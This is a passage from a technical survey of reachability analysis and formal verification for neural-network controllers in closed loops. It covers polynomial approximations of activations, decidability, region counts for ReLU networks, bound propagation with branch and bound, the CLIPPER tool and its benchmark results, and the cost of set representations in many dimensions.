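Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial improves the approximation only within a limited distance of the expansion point. Tanh is smooth on the real line, but as a function of a complex number it has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at ±iπ/2. A Taylor series converges only at points closer to the expansion point than the nearest pole. For tanh expanded at zero, that distance is π/2, or about 1.57. The nearest poles of sigmoid are at ±iπ, so its series at zero converges within a distance of about 3.14.

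Xie and Alanwar turn this into a limit on verification. Let d be the distance from the centre of the range to the nearest pole and let tol be the largest remainder the analyst will accept. For large degrees N, a Taylor abstraction can cover a half-width of at most about

d · tol^(1/N),

which stays below d when tol is small. A range centred at m lies √(m² + π²) from the nearest pole of sigmoid, so the limit is tightest at m = 0, where the neuron is halfway between its two extremes. Large weights make this worse. A neuron that computes tanh(10x) reaches its limit when x varies by only 0.157 in each direction.

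### Bernstein polynomials

A Bernstein polynomial approximates a function from its values at evenly spaced points. On [0, 1], the polynomial of degree N is

B(s) = Σ f(k/N) · C(N, k) · sᵏ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The method stores the values f(k/N). At every s, the other factors are non-negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial always lies between the smallest and the largest stored value.

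Constructing a Bernstein polynomial requires no derivatives, so an analyst can approximate the whole controller at once and bound the remainder with a Lipschitz constant, as the tool ReachNN does. With several inputs, the evenly spaced points at which the network is evaluated form a grid. Using degree three in each input requires 256 network evaluations for four inputs and almost 17 million for twelve.

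The remainder also shrinks slowly. For a smooth function, it roughly halves when the degree doubles. (Xie and Alanwar give this rate for all Lipschitz functions, but for a function with a corner, such as ReLU, the remainder shrinks only like 1/√N in the degree N.) However, Bernstein polynomials, unlike Taylor polynomials, do not diverge when the range extends farther than the nearest pole. For sigmoid on [−4, 4], raising the degree from 4 to 64 reduces the largest Bernstein error from 0.092 to 0.010, while the Taylor error rises from 0.82 to 1.6 million.

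### Polynomial zonotopes and the Chebyshev version

A Taylor model keeps its leftover error in an interval for each quantity. A polynomial zonotope can also record how the errors in different coordinates are related. It is the set of all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1. The analyst stores the centre c, the vectors Gᵢ and Hⱼ, and a table E of whole-number exponents. The factors α appear in several coordinates at once, so they keep the state linked to the command. Each β represents an independent error. For example, the set

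{(α, 0.988α − 0.235α³ + 0.009β)}

contains every pair (x, tanh x) for x between −1 and 1 and follows the bend of the curve closely.

A polynomial map of a polynomial zonotope is another polynomial zonotope, so a plant with polynomial equations adds no error. The program replaces each activation with a polynomial on its input range and represents the remainder with a new β term. A layer of 200 tanh neurons can therefore add as many as 200 β terms. To limit their number, the program periodically merges many of them into a box. This is the second place where the error can grow, because the box loses the links between coordinates.

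Any polynomial with a proved error bound can do the replacing. Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial by a Chebyshev interpolant, which agrees with the activation at N + 1 points chosen to lie closer together near the ends of the range. For a cubic on [−1, 1], these points are ±0.383 and ±0.924. If M bounds the size of the activation's (N + 1)-th derivative on a range of half-width w, the two errors satisfy

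Taylor: error ≤ M w^(N+1) / (N + 1)!

Chebyshev: error ≤ M w^(N+1) / ((N + 1)! · 2ᴺ).

A second bound, used for wide ranges, depends on an ellipse around the range instead of a disc around its centre. The ellipse can always be made thin enough to avoid the poles, so a polynomial of high enough degree gives the needed accuracy for a range of any width. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. On [−4, 4], the Chebyshev error for sigmoid falls from 0.031 at degree 4 to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at degree 64.

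The gain in closed loops is smaller. One of the test systems is TORA, a competition benchmark in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring. With the published initial sets, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions proved the same claims, and their reachable sets agreed to eight digits. The difference appeared only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set. At degree 4 with the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version completed the run for initial sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times the published width.

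On two other systems, one with a sigmoid gate, the Taylor enclosure blew up after about 20 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved the specification. This happens only for a fairly narrow range of initial sets, since the Chebyshev version's limit on the size of the initial set was only 9% to 22% higher than the Taylor version's on these systems. Xie and Alanwar had earlier measured a gain of 33% to 38%, but they found that their Taylor baseline used needlessly loose remainders and corrected it. Splitting the initial set can also close much of the gap. In one test, the Taylor version needed two pieces where the Chebyshev version needed one, and for larger sets it needed three instead of two and four instead of three.

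Xie and Alanwar attribute the remaining limit to the boxes that carry the errors from step to step. In some runs, the sets computed by both versions diverged although the true reachable sets shrank to a point. Their proofs also cover only the discrete-time model, so a proof about the continuous-time plant would need an additional error term.

Softmax needs a further step because each of its outputs depends on all the scores. Evaluating the formula directly can fail on wide sets, where the computed range of the denominator may include zero. Xie and Alanwar instead rewrite each output as a chain of one-variable functions. With three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two other scores and sᵢ. Then the i-th probability is

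sigmoid(−d₁ − log(1 + e^(d₂ − d₁))).

A small test measured how far the scores could vary before the winner might change. The true limit was 0.750. Interval arithmetic proved that the winner stays the same up to 0.456, and the Chebyshev version proved it up to 0.622 at degree 4.

### Replacing tanh by straight pieces

Another option is to approximate tanh with a piecewise-linear function by joining points on its curve, equally spaced in x, with chords. On [−3, 3], a spacing of 0.5 gives 12 pieces and an error of at most 0.024. Reducing the spacing to 0.05 gives 120 pieces and lowers the error bound by a factor of 100, to 0.00024.

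Each corner between two pieces requires one ReLU neuron. With 12 pieces there are 11 corners, so a controller with 60 tanh neurons becomes one with 660 ReLU neurons. With 120 pieces, it becomes one with 7,140. In the exact method, a neuron whose input covers the whole range would cut each set into 12 or 120 parts. A neuron whose input varies by less than the spacing between corners crosses at most one corner, so splitting the initial set first keeps the number of cuts down.

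A proof about the replacement network does not automatically apply to the original. The analyst needs a bound on how far apart their commands can be. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, the error e after each layer satisfies

e_new ≤ S · e_old + ε,

where ε is the error of one replaced neuron and S is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of the layer. With three hidden layers and S = 5, the errors are ε, 6ε and 31ε, and an output neuron with the same weight sum raises the last one to 155ε. The 120-piece version then guarantees the command to within about 0.04, which the plant model can treat as a disturbance. The 12-piece version only guarantees it to within 3.7, which would usually be useless.

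The bound uses the worst case at every neuron. A mixed-integer program can instead give each neuron its own upper and lower piecewise-linear bounds, much as *OVERT* bounds the plant. Akinwande and colleagues object in *Closing the Loop* that such programs do not scale to large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, refines its enclosures only where necessary for a proof.

A manufacturer can avoid the error bound by installing the piecewise-linear network in the machine. The exact proof then applies to the controller in use, as with the rounding step in Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu study. The designer then has to check that the new controller still performs well.

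### Whether an exact algorithm could exist

None of these methods computes exact reachable sets, but an algorithm might still answer the yes-or-no safety question correctly in every case without them. A class of questions is called decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The exact method is such an algorithm for ReLU networks with rational weights and specifications made of linear inequalities.

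*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer et al., 2018) shows that a reachability question about a sigmoid network with rational parameters can be written as a formula about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The exponential appears because y = sigmoid(s) means y(1 + e⁻ˢ) = 1. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide whether any such formula is true, and the problem is still open. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

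Suppose that no linear combination of the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are zero. According to Schanuel's conjecture, at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are then algebraically independent, meaning that no non-zero polynomial with rational coefficients vanishes on them. If the conjecture holds, sigmoid reachability is decidable. For networks with a single hidden layer, *Verisig* proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the parameters.

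In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues consider networks with rational weights that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a further function, written τ. They show that verification of this whole class is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem, an open question in logic, has a positive answer. The equivalence does not automatically extend to networks that use only some of these functions, as the single-layer result for sigmoid illustrates.

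Whether the problem is decidable remains open, and the difficulty concerns cases without any margin. *Verisig* notes that the problem becomes decidable if the analyst relaxes all constraints by a small rational number δ. An algorithm may then classify a safe system as unsafe if it comes within δ of violating the specification. This is often acceptable in engineering, since few people would want to certify an aircraft that clears the forbidden zone by a billionth of a foot. Isac and colleagues also prove that approximate reachability is NP-complete. ReLU verification is NP-complete too, so all known algorithms for either problem can take exponential time in the worst case.

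### Is ReLU easier in practice?

The competition's TORA results seem to contradict the idea that ReLU controllers are easier to verify. The benchmark comes with three controllers, and these are the 2026 times that Sasaki and colleagues report:

| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | "ReLU/tanh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 65.6 s, 240 boxes | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |
| CORA | 9.0 s | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s, 12 boxes | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |

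JuliaReach took more than 400 times as long for the ReLU controller as for the sigmoid one, and CORA took about twice as long. CROWN-Reach took less time for the ReLU controller, even though it had to split the initial set in that case.

The three problems differ in much more than the activation. The ReLU controller acts once per second and must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 s. The other two act every half second and must bring the cart's position and speed into a goal region within 5 s. The ReLU problem's initial set is 0.1 wide in every variable, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the others, so its volume is more than 400 times as large.

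This difference in size accounts for most of JuliaReach's result. The 240 boxes it used for the ReLU problem have widths between 0.02 and 0.033, close to those of the whole initial set in the sigmoid problem. Each box took about 0.27 s on average, less than twice the sigmoid time, although the analysis covered four times as many seconds of the plant's motion and twice as many network decisions. A year earlier, JuliaReach took 232 s on the ReLU problem. That time fell mainly because the developers rewrote the libraries that analyse the plant.

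Sasaki and colleagues describe both faster controllers as having sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but elsewhere they call one of them "ReLU/tanh". If that label is right, JuliaReach was fastest on a network whose hidden neurons are all ReLU.

None of these tools used the main advantage of ReLU, because none computed exact images. The plant contains a sine, so the closed loop would not be piecewise affine even with a ReLU controller. JuliaReach encloses each network's output in a zonotope. A stable ReLU neuron adds no error to this enclosure, but an unstable one can cause more error than a tanh neuron. On [−w, w], the parallel band around ReLU has half-width w/4, which is 0.25 for w = 1 and 0.0125 for w = 0.05. For tanh, the half-widths are 0.082 and about 0.000016. The tanh band shrinks faster because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval, whereas ReLU has a corner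 at zero.

A fair comparison would require training controllers with different activations for the same plant and giving the tools the same initial set, horizon and specification. The TORA results show only that a smooth controller does not always take longer to verify.

When a safety proof fails for a ReLU controller, every violation that exact star sets find is real. With an enclosed tanh neuron, the linear program's solution may use an error β that the real neuron never produces, so the violation can be spurious and must be checked like one found with *OVERT*'s enclosed plants. A confirmed violation or a completed safety proof is as reliable as it would be for a ReLU controller.

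## Deep networks and long horizons

For a ReLU controller and a piecewise-affine plant, the exact reachable set at each step is a union of polyhedra, but there can be far too many for a computer to list. Deeper networks and longer runs raise the number in the same way, because T steps of a controller with L layers amount to a single network of about T × L layers, as in the trapezium network of Hashemi and colleagues. The cruise controller has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, so its fifty decisions correspond to a network with 250 hidden layers and 5,000 neurons.

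### Two neurons and a million pieces

Take the plant x′ = x + u, the initial set [0, 1] and the controller

u = ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

On [0, 1] the closed loop is

F(x) = 2x if x ≤ 0.5

F(x) = 2 − 2x if x ≥ 0.5.

Mathematicians call this the tent map because its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The map stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, so every further step turns each straight piece of the graph into a complete tent. After T steps, the state is a piecewise-linear function of the starting state, with 2^T pieces. At T = 20, the function has 1,048,576 pieces, although the unrolled network has only 40 neurons. A network with one input and a single hidden layer gains at most one piece per neuron, so it would need 1,048,575 neurons to produce the same graph.

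The exact star algorithm cuts each star at 0.5 and follows every piece, so the number of stars doubles at every step. If each star takes a millisecond to process, 20 steps take about 17 minutes, 30 steps take 12 days and 40 steps take 35 years.

Yet the reachable set is [0, 1] at every step, and each of the million stars covers that same interval. If the analyst notices after one step that both stars cover [0, 1] and keeps only one, the computation never grows. It can even stop there, since [0, 1] is invariant.

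The map from start to finish is therefore very complicated, even though the set of states it produces is a single interval, [0, 1]. Proving a safety claim about individual steps requires only the reachable set at each step. Tracing an unsafe state back to its starting state requires the map, and proving a claim that links several steps may also require it. For example, no run of this loop exceeds 0.9 at two successive steps, because a state x above 0.9 is followed by 2 − 2x, which is below 0.2. This can't be proved just from knowing that both reachable sets are [0, 1].

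### Why merging is hard in general

On a line, a program can merge overlapping intervals by sorting their end points. In two or more dimensions, the union of two polyhedra is usually not a polyhedron. Two overlapping rectangles can form an L, and the smallest polyhedron that contains the L also contains part of its empty corner.

The program could instead drop any polyhedron that the others already cover. If a single other polyhedron covers it and both are stored as inequalities, linear programs can verify this quickly. Verification is much harder when covering it takes several polyhedra together. For example, a cube can have one coordinate for each logical variable, with the upper half of each coordinate's range meaning "true" and the lower half "false". A box that restricts the first coordinate to its upper half and the third to its lower half then represents the condition "variable 1 is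 true and variable 3 is false". A collection of such boxes covers the whole cube exactly when every assignment of true and false satisfies at least one of the conditions. Every known algorithm for deciding this can take exponential time in the worst case, so the same is true of deciding whether polyhedra cover another polyhedron.

Star sets add another difficulty because different descriptions can represent the same set. After one step of the tent loop, the two stars are {2α : 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5} and {2 − 2α : 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1}. Both equal [0, 1], but they have no inequality in common, so comparing their inequalities does not show that they are equal. Merging them also discards α, the starting state.

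### How many pieces to expect

Consider a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each. In the first layer, each neuron changes sign along a hyperplane, the flat boundary where its input is zero. According to a standard result in geometry, n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most

S = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On each region the network so far is affine, so the next layer cuts the region with at most n further hyperplanes and produces at most S parts. The whole network therefore has at most S^L regions.

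Some networks come fairly close to this bound. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) how layers can fold the input space onto itself, as the tent map does. If n is at least d, they obtain a network with at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) · S

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down.

A VerticalCAS network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, so S = 1,351. The maximum number of regions for a network of this shape is between 2.9 trillion and 4.5 × 10^15. But the initial set in that benchmark is a line segment, which each layer can split into at most 21 times as many pieces, so the limit falls to 21^5, or about four million.

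Such bounds describe the worst choice of weights. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick studied networks with suitably scaled random weights and biases. If such a network has N neurons, the average number of regions in a fixed box grows no faster than N^d, regardless of how the neurons are divided into layers. Along a line, the number is roughly proportional to N, so a network with a hundred neurons would typically have hundreds of pieces instead of millions. In their experiments, training did not change the count much.

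These averages do not carry over to the unrolled loop, which repeats the same weights at every step. The tent loop produces its million pieces with 40 neurons and one input, where a random network of the same size would have a few dozen. It is an extreme case because it doubles distances at every step. A controller that stabilizes its plant shrinks the set instead, and a small set crosses few boundaries between pieces. This may be why Hashemi and colleagues could carry exact star sets through 900 layers in under 20 minutes for one of their trained plants. In the unicycle benchmark, a car model whose controller has 500 neurons, Akinwande and colleagues found only seven unstable neurons in a first pass over the run.

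### What no algorithm can avoid

A faster algorithm might avoid listing the pieces, but the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps any point in a polyhedral input set into a polyhedral output set. Schilling and Zimmermann note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof, mainly concerning how a computer represents real numbers.

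A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose we have a list of logical clauses such as "a or b or not c" and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and make each variable an input of the network. The clause fails only if a = b = 0 and c = 1, so the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice. Two more neurons restrict each input x to whole values, because for x between 0 and 1 the sum

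ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

equals 0.5 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The output set requires each of these sums to be 0.5 and each clause neuron to be 0. An input reaches this set exactly when it satisfies all the clauses.

This construction needs only one hidden layer, so even shallow networks can be hard to verify. The slow part is finding the correct on-off pattern of the neurons. Once that pattern is known, a single linear program can confirm the answer.

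Over a finite horizon, an exact algorithm eventually finishes. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that without a horizon, it is undecidable whether a ReLU control loop ever reaches a target set. In their proof, the plant only turns the network's output into the next state. The network simulates a two-counter machine, a simple program whose instructions can increase a counter, decrease it, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops.

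The state is the current line number and the two counters. Three ReLU neurons can form a spike, like the one in the first section, that equals 1 at one chosen line number and 0 at all other whole numbers. Let s be its value and c a counter. On that line, c + s adds 1 to the counter, and ReLU(c − s) subtracts 1 from it without going below zero. ReLU(s − c) equals 1 only if the program is on that line and the counter is zero, which is the condition for a jump. The loop reaches the last line exactly when the program stops.

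The result holds for networks with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, starting from a single state. The counters in this construction can grow without limit, but bounding all values does not remove the problem. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose activation is in effect ReLU capped at 1.

Computing the exact reachable sets of an unsafe piecewise-affine loop will still find the violation after finitely many steps. An invariant set can prove that a particular loop is safe, as it does for the tent loop, but no algorithm can decide safety for all piecewise-affine loops.

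### Replacing two branches by a triangle

Analysts avoid the growing list of pieces by accepting a larger set. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the triangle relaxation replaces the two branches of ReLU by the conditions

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where a is the neuron's output. This is the triangle used earlier, and it is tallest at z = 0, where a can be as large as −ul/(u − l). For a range from −1 to 1 that is 0.5, although the true output is 0.

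A linear program with one triangle per unstable neuron can still take too long to solve for a large network. Bound propagation simplifies each triangle by keeping the upper edge and replacing the two lower edges with a single lower bound a ≥ λz, where λ is between 0 and 1. Every neuron's output then lies between two linear functions of its input.

To find an upper bound on an output, the algorithm starts at the last layer and replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluating the resulting linear expression over a box takes almost no computation. The maximum comes from setting each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive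 and to the lower end otherwise.

In the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), each neuron's input z lies between −2 and 2, so its output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3 on the square. Interval arithmetic gave 4, and the exact maximum is 2.

The tent loop shows how much the choice of λ matters. The neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) is at most x/2, so

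x′ ≥ 2x − 4(x/2) = 0.

Its lower line gives

x′ ≤ 2x − 4λ(x − 0.5).

This bound reaches 2 on [0, 1] when λ is 0 or 1, but equals 1 everywhere when λ = 0.5. One pass of bound propagation with λ = 0.5 therefore proves that [0, 1] is invariant, without enumerating the million pieces. But λ = 0.5 removes x from the bound, so it cannot prove that the state never exceeds 0.9 twice in a row. Setting λ = 1 does prove this, because it gives x′ ≤ 2 − 2x, which is below 0.2 whenever x > 0.9.

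Every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good value and stop at any time without risking a false proof. The verification tool α,β-CROWN searches by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to prove the claim, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part again. Suppose the claim for the two-neuron example is y < 2.5. The bound of 3 does not prove it, so the verifier splits on the sign of z₁ = x₁ + x₂.

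- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This case is proved.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z₁ and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3. The verifier has to split this case on the sign of z₂.
- With both signs fixed, y is at most 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, so the proof is complete.

The search needed only three subproblems, although there are four possible sign patterns. With many neurons the reduction can be enormous, because one successful bound near the start of the search covers every pattern below it.

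A split also adds a condition on the inputs, but ordinary bound propagation over a box does not use it. For example, a neuron ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1 outputs x on the branch x ≥ 0, but the smallest x in the box is −1, so the lower bound is −1. To include the condition, α,β-CROWN subtracts βx from the output for some β ≥ 0. Since x is not negative on this branch, x − βx is at most x, and its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound. Setting β = 1 raises this bound from −1 to the correct value of 0. The program searches for a good β as it does for λ.

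The subproblems are independent, and Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of subproblems still grows exponentially in the worst case, so branch and bound does not get around the problem's NP-completeness. Branch and bound works when most subproblems have some margin.

### How slack grows with the horizon

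Splitting reduces the error within one evaluation of the network. Over a long run, the wrapping effect described earlier adds a separate error, even when the loop is linear and the bounds on each step are exact.

Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, and the initial set is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is the same square with its corners on the axes. The smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes extends to √2, about 1.41, in each direction. Rotating this box and enclosing it again multiplies its width by √2 again. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the initial square, although every state is still at its original distance from the origin.

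The box grows more over a full turn when the steps are shorter. Eight steps of 45 degrees enlarge it by a factor of 16, while steps of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, enlarge it by a factor of nearly 300. As the steps shrink toward zero, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535.

Over-approximation error stays bounded if each step shrinks the error already in the computed set, and grows without limit if each step magnifies it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and each enclosure adds a new error ε. If ρ = 0.99, the total never exceeds 100ε, however long the run. If ρ = 1.01, the total is about 64ε after 50 steps and more than 14,000ε after 500.

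The remedy is the symbolic computation described earlier, which expresses the state at step t through linear bounds in the starting state. Rotations then cause no error, because a composition of linear maps is linear. But the unrolled network is much deeper, and the errors from its unstable neurons and from a nonlinear plant remain.

### CLIPPER: branch and bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies bound propagation and branch and bound to the unrolled loop. The unrolled graph contains one copy of the controller and one of the plant for each step, and its inputs are the starting state and the disturbances at all steps.

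CLIPPER uses the grid-based enclosures of OvertPoly for the plant's nonlinear functions. It simplifies each enclosure to one plane below the function and one above, so that bounds can pass through the plant as they pass through a neuron. The algorithm chooses a slope for each plane, then shifts the lower plane until it lies below all the stored lower values and the upper plane until it lies above all the stored upper values. Since any choice of slope gives a sound bound, the program can adjust the slopes by gradient descent, as it does with λ.

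CLIPPER can split the problem by dividing either the range of a neuron's input or the range of one state variable at any step of the run. Splitting a state variable at step 0 divides the initial set. Splitting the position at step 15, for example, separates the runs whose position at that step is below some value from those whose position is above it. Each half then has smaller ranges and tighter planes at step 15, and the program recomputes the boxes for all later steps. To choose a split, it uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each candidate would help.

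Like *OVERT*, CLIPPER combines boxes computed one step at a time with a symbolic computation over several steps. It uses the symbolic computation only where a box is too loose to prove the claim.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from nine systems in the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time. The specification holds in eight of them. These are the times in seconds for those eight:

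| Problem | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard | 30 | 865 | 265 | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation, robust | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | unsupported |
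| Quadrotor | 50 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |

In the other four problems, sampled runs indicate that the specification is false, and CLIPPER computed reachable sets without proving anything. The paper's figure of 10 problems solved out of 12 includes these four as well as the six proofs. By the same count, CORA solved eight and immrax seven. The comparison puts the competing tools at a slight disadvantage. CROWN-Reach, which solved four, has no discrete-time mode, so the experimenters had to change its source code. On the cruise control problem, CORA ran with a coarser setting than usual to avoid crashing.

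CLIPPER is slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect of CLIPPER's boxes. In both problems, the vehicle's heading turns, which rotates the reachable set. CORA stores polynomial zonotopes, which can rotate with the set.

With 96 subproblems in each case, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but took 15% to 25% longer. Splitting neurons remains untested in practice, because CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of the competition problems. The controllers in those problems are small, and most of the error came from the plant.

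### What the discrete-time model changes

All of CLIPPER's proofs concern the competition's discrete-time model, which behaves very differently from the continuous one for some of these plants. Sasaki and colleagues list three of the four specifications that are false in the discrete-time model, two for TORA and one for the single pendulum, as proved by several tools for the continuous plant.

The TORA cart has no friction, so apart from a small push from its arm, it swings on its spring with constant amplitude. The discrete model multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + h²) at each step of h seconds. With h = 0.5, the amplitude triples in ten steps, and the cart misses its goal region.

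The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the six proofs. For TORA with the ReLU controller, the paper gives a step of 1 s and requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2. Starting from the middle of the initial set, the cart's position goes from 0.65 to 0, then −1.33, then about −2.7. The arm can change the last value by at most 0.1, so no controller could satisfy the specification. Yet the paper reports that five tools proved this one does. Either the experiment used a different step from the one stated, or these results are wrong.

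### The horizons and networks reached so far

CartPole has by far the longest horizon in the 2026 competition, measured in control steps. A network moves a cart to balance a pole, updating its command every 0.02 s for 10 s. That takes 500 steps, compared with 50 for cruise control. During the last two seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The position and angle can start up to 0.1 from zero, so the computed set has to shrink by a factor of 100 in both, despite the over-approximation error from 500 steps.

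CORA proved the claim in 227 s, but only after the initial range of each of the four state variables was reduced to 40% of its width. The proof therefore covers 2.6% of the original initial set by volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the methods more conservative. This fits the rotation example, where shorter steps enlarged the box more.

The competition's networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, which is the task in a separate competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place and CORA in sixth. The benchmarks include image classifiers such as VGG-16, which in its standard form has 16 layers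 and about 138 million weights, roughly 76,000 times as many as the cruise controller has.

In a typical VNN-COMP problem, the verifier must determine whether small changes to one image can change the network's classification. It bounds a single evaluation over a small input set, and no output is fed back into the network. Even when the competition includes a large network, the tools may not be able to settle every question about it.

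An emergency-braking system comes closer to putting a large network in a loop. Its state has only two variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and its plant is linear. Its controller reads camera images, which a second network generates from the distance, so each step passes through two networks with convolutional layers. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided the states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each one safe by unrolling several steps into a single network for α,β-CROWN to verify. The longest unrolling they reported was three steps, or 0.15 s of driving, and 3,868 cells remained undecided.

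Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to those cells. It settled 1,116 of them, partly with a stopping-distance calculation that does not analyse the network, and left 2,752 open. They expect the remaining cells to require splitting the controller's neurons, which CLIPPER supports but again did not select.

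## States with many dimensions

Each variable in the plant's state adds a dimension to the sets. More dimensions can increase the memory needed to store a set and the computation needed to operate on it, split the initial set into boxes, and handle the neurons that a wide set leaves unstable. These four requirements grow at different rates, and a good set representation can avoid some of them.

### Storing a set and operating on it

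A 12-dimensional box has 24 facets, or flat sides, and 4,096 vertices, so even the vertex list fits easily in memory. Polynomials grow faster with dimension than inequality lists do. A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) coefficients, so one of degree 5 can have 126 with four variables and 6,188 with twelve.

Operations on general polyhedra cause more trouble, because their results can be exponentially larger than their inputs. Take the set

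|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₂| ≤ 1.

It has 24 vertices, at 1 and −1 on each axis, but 4,096 facets, one for every choice of signs. Vertex enumeration turns a list of inequalities into a list of vertices. It has the opposite problem with the box above, which has few facets but many vertices.

Projection, which drops some of the coordinates, can cause the same growth. Add twelve variables tᵢ and require

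−tᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i, and t₁ + … + t₁₂ ≤ 1.

These 25 inequalities define a polyhedron in 24 dimensions. Dropping the tᵢ leaves the set above, so any algorithm that returns the result as inequalities must write down 4,096 of them. Fourier–Motzkin elimination can also produce many redundant inequalities. Removing one variable from m inequalities can leave m²/4, so 24 inequalities can become 144, then 5,184, then 6.7 million.

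To add a set of disturbances to a set of next states, an analyst computes their Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from the other. The Minkowski sum of 50 line segments in 12 dimensions can have 2 · C(50, 11) facets, or about 75 billion.

Star sets avoid these lists by keeping the extra variables. The 25 inequalities above already describe a star with 24 coefficients. To project a star, the program deletes rows from its centre and basis. To add two stars, it adds their centres, puts their bases side by side and keeps both lists of inequalities. This leaves computation for later, because finding the range of a coordinate takes two linear programs, and each sum adds variables to them. A bounding box in 12 dimensions therefore takes 24 linear programs.

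A zonotope stores the sum of 50 segments as a centre and 50 generators, which takes 612 numbers in 12 dimensions. The sum of the absolute values in one row of the generator matrix is how far that coordinate can vary on either side of the centre, so the program can find its range without a linear program. However, cutting a zonotope with an inequality usually produces a set that is not a zonotope, so when an unstable ReLU neuron splits the set, the program has to enclose each half in a larger zonotope.

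Intervals describe a set in 12 dimensions with only 24 numbers, but they discard every relationship between coordinates. The resulting loss of precision can get worse as the dimension rises. A disc fills 79% of the smallest square around it, while a 12-dimensional ball fills 0.03% of the smallest box around it. The corners of that box are about 3.5 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

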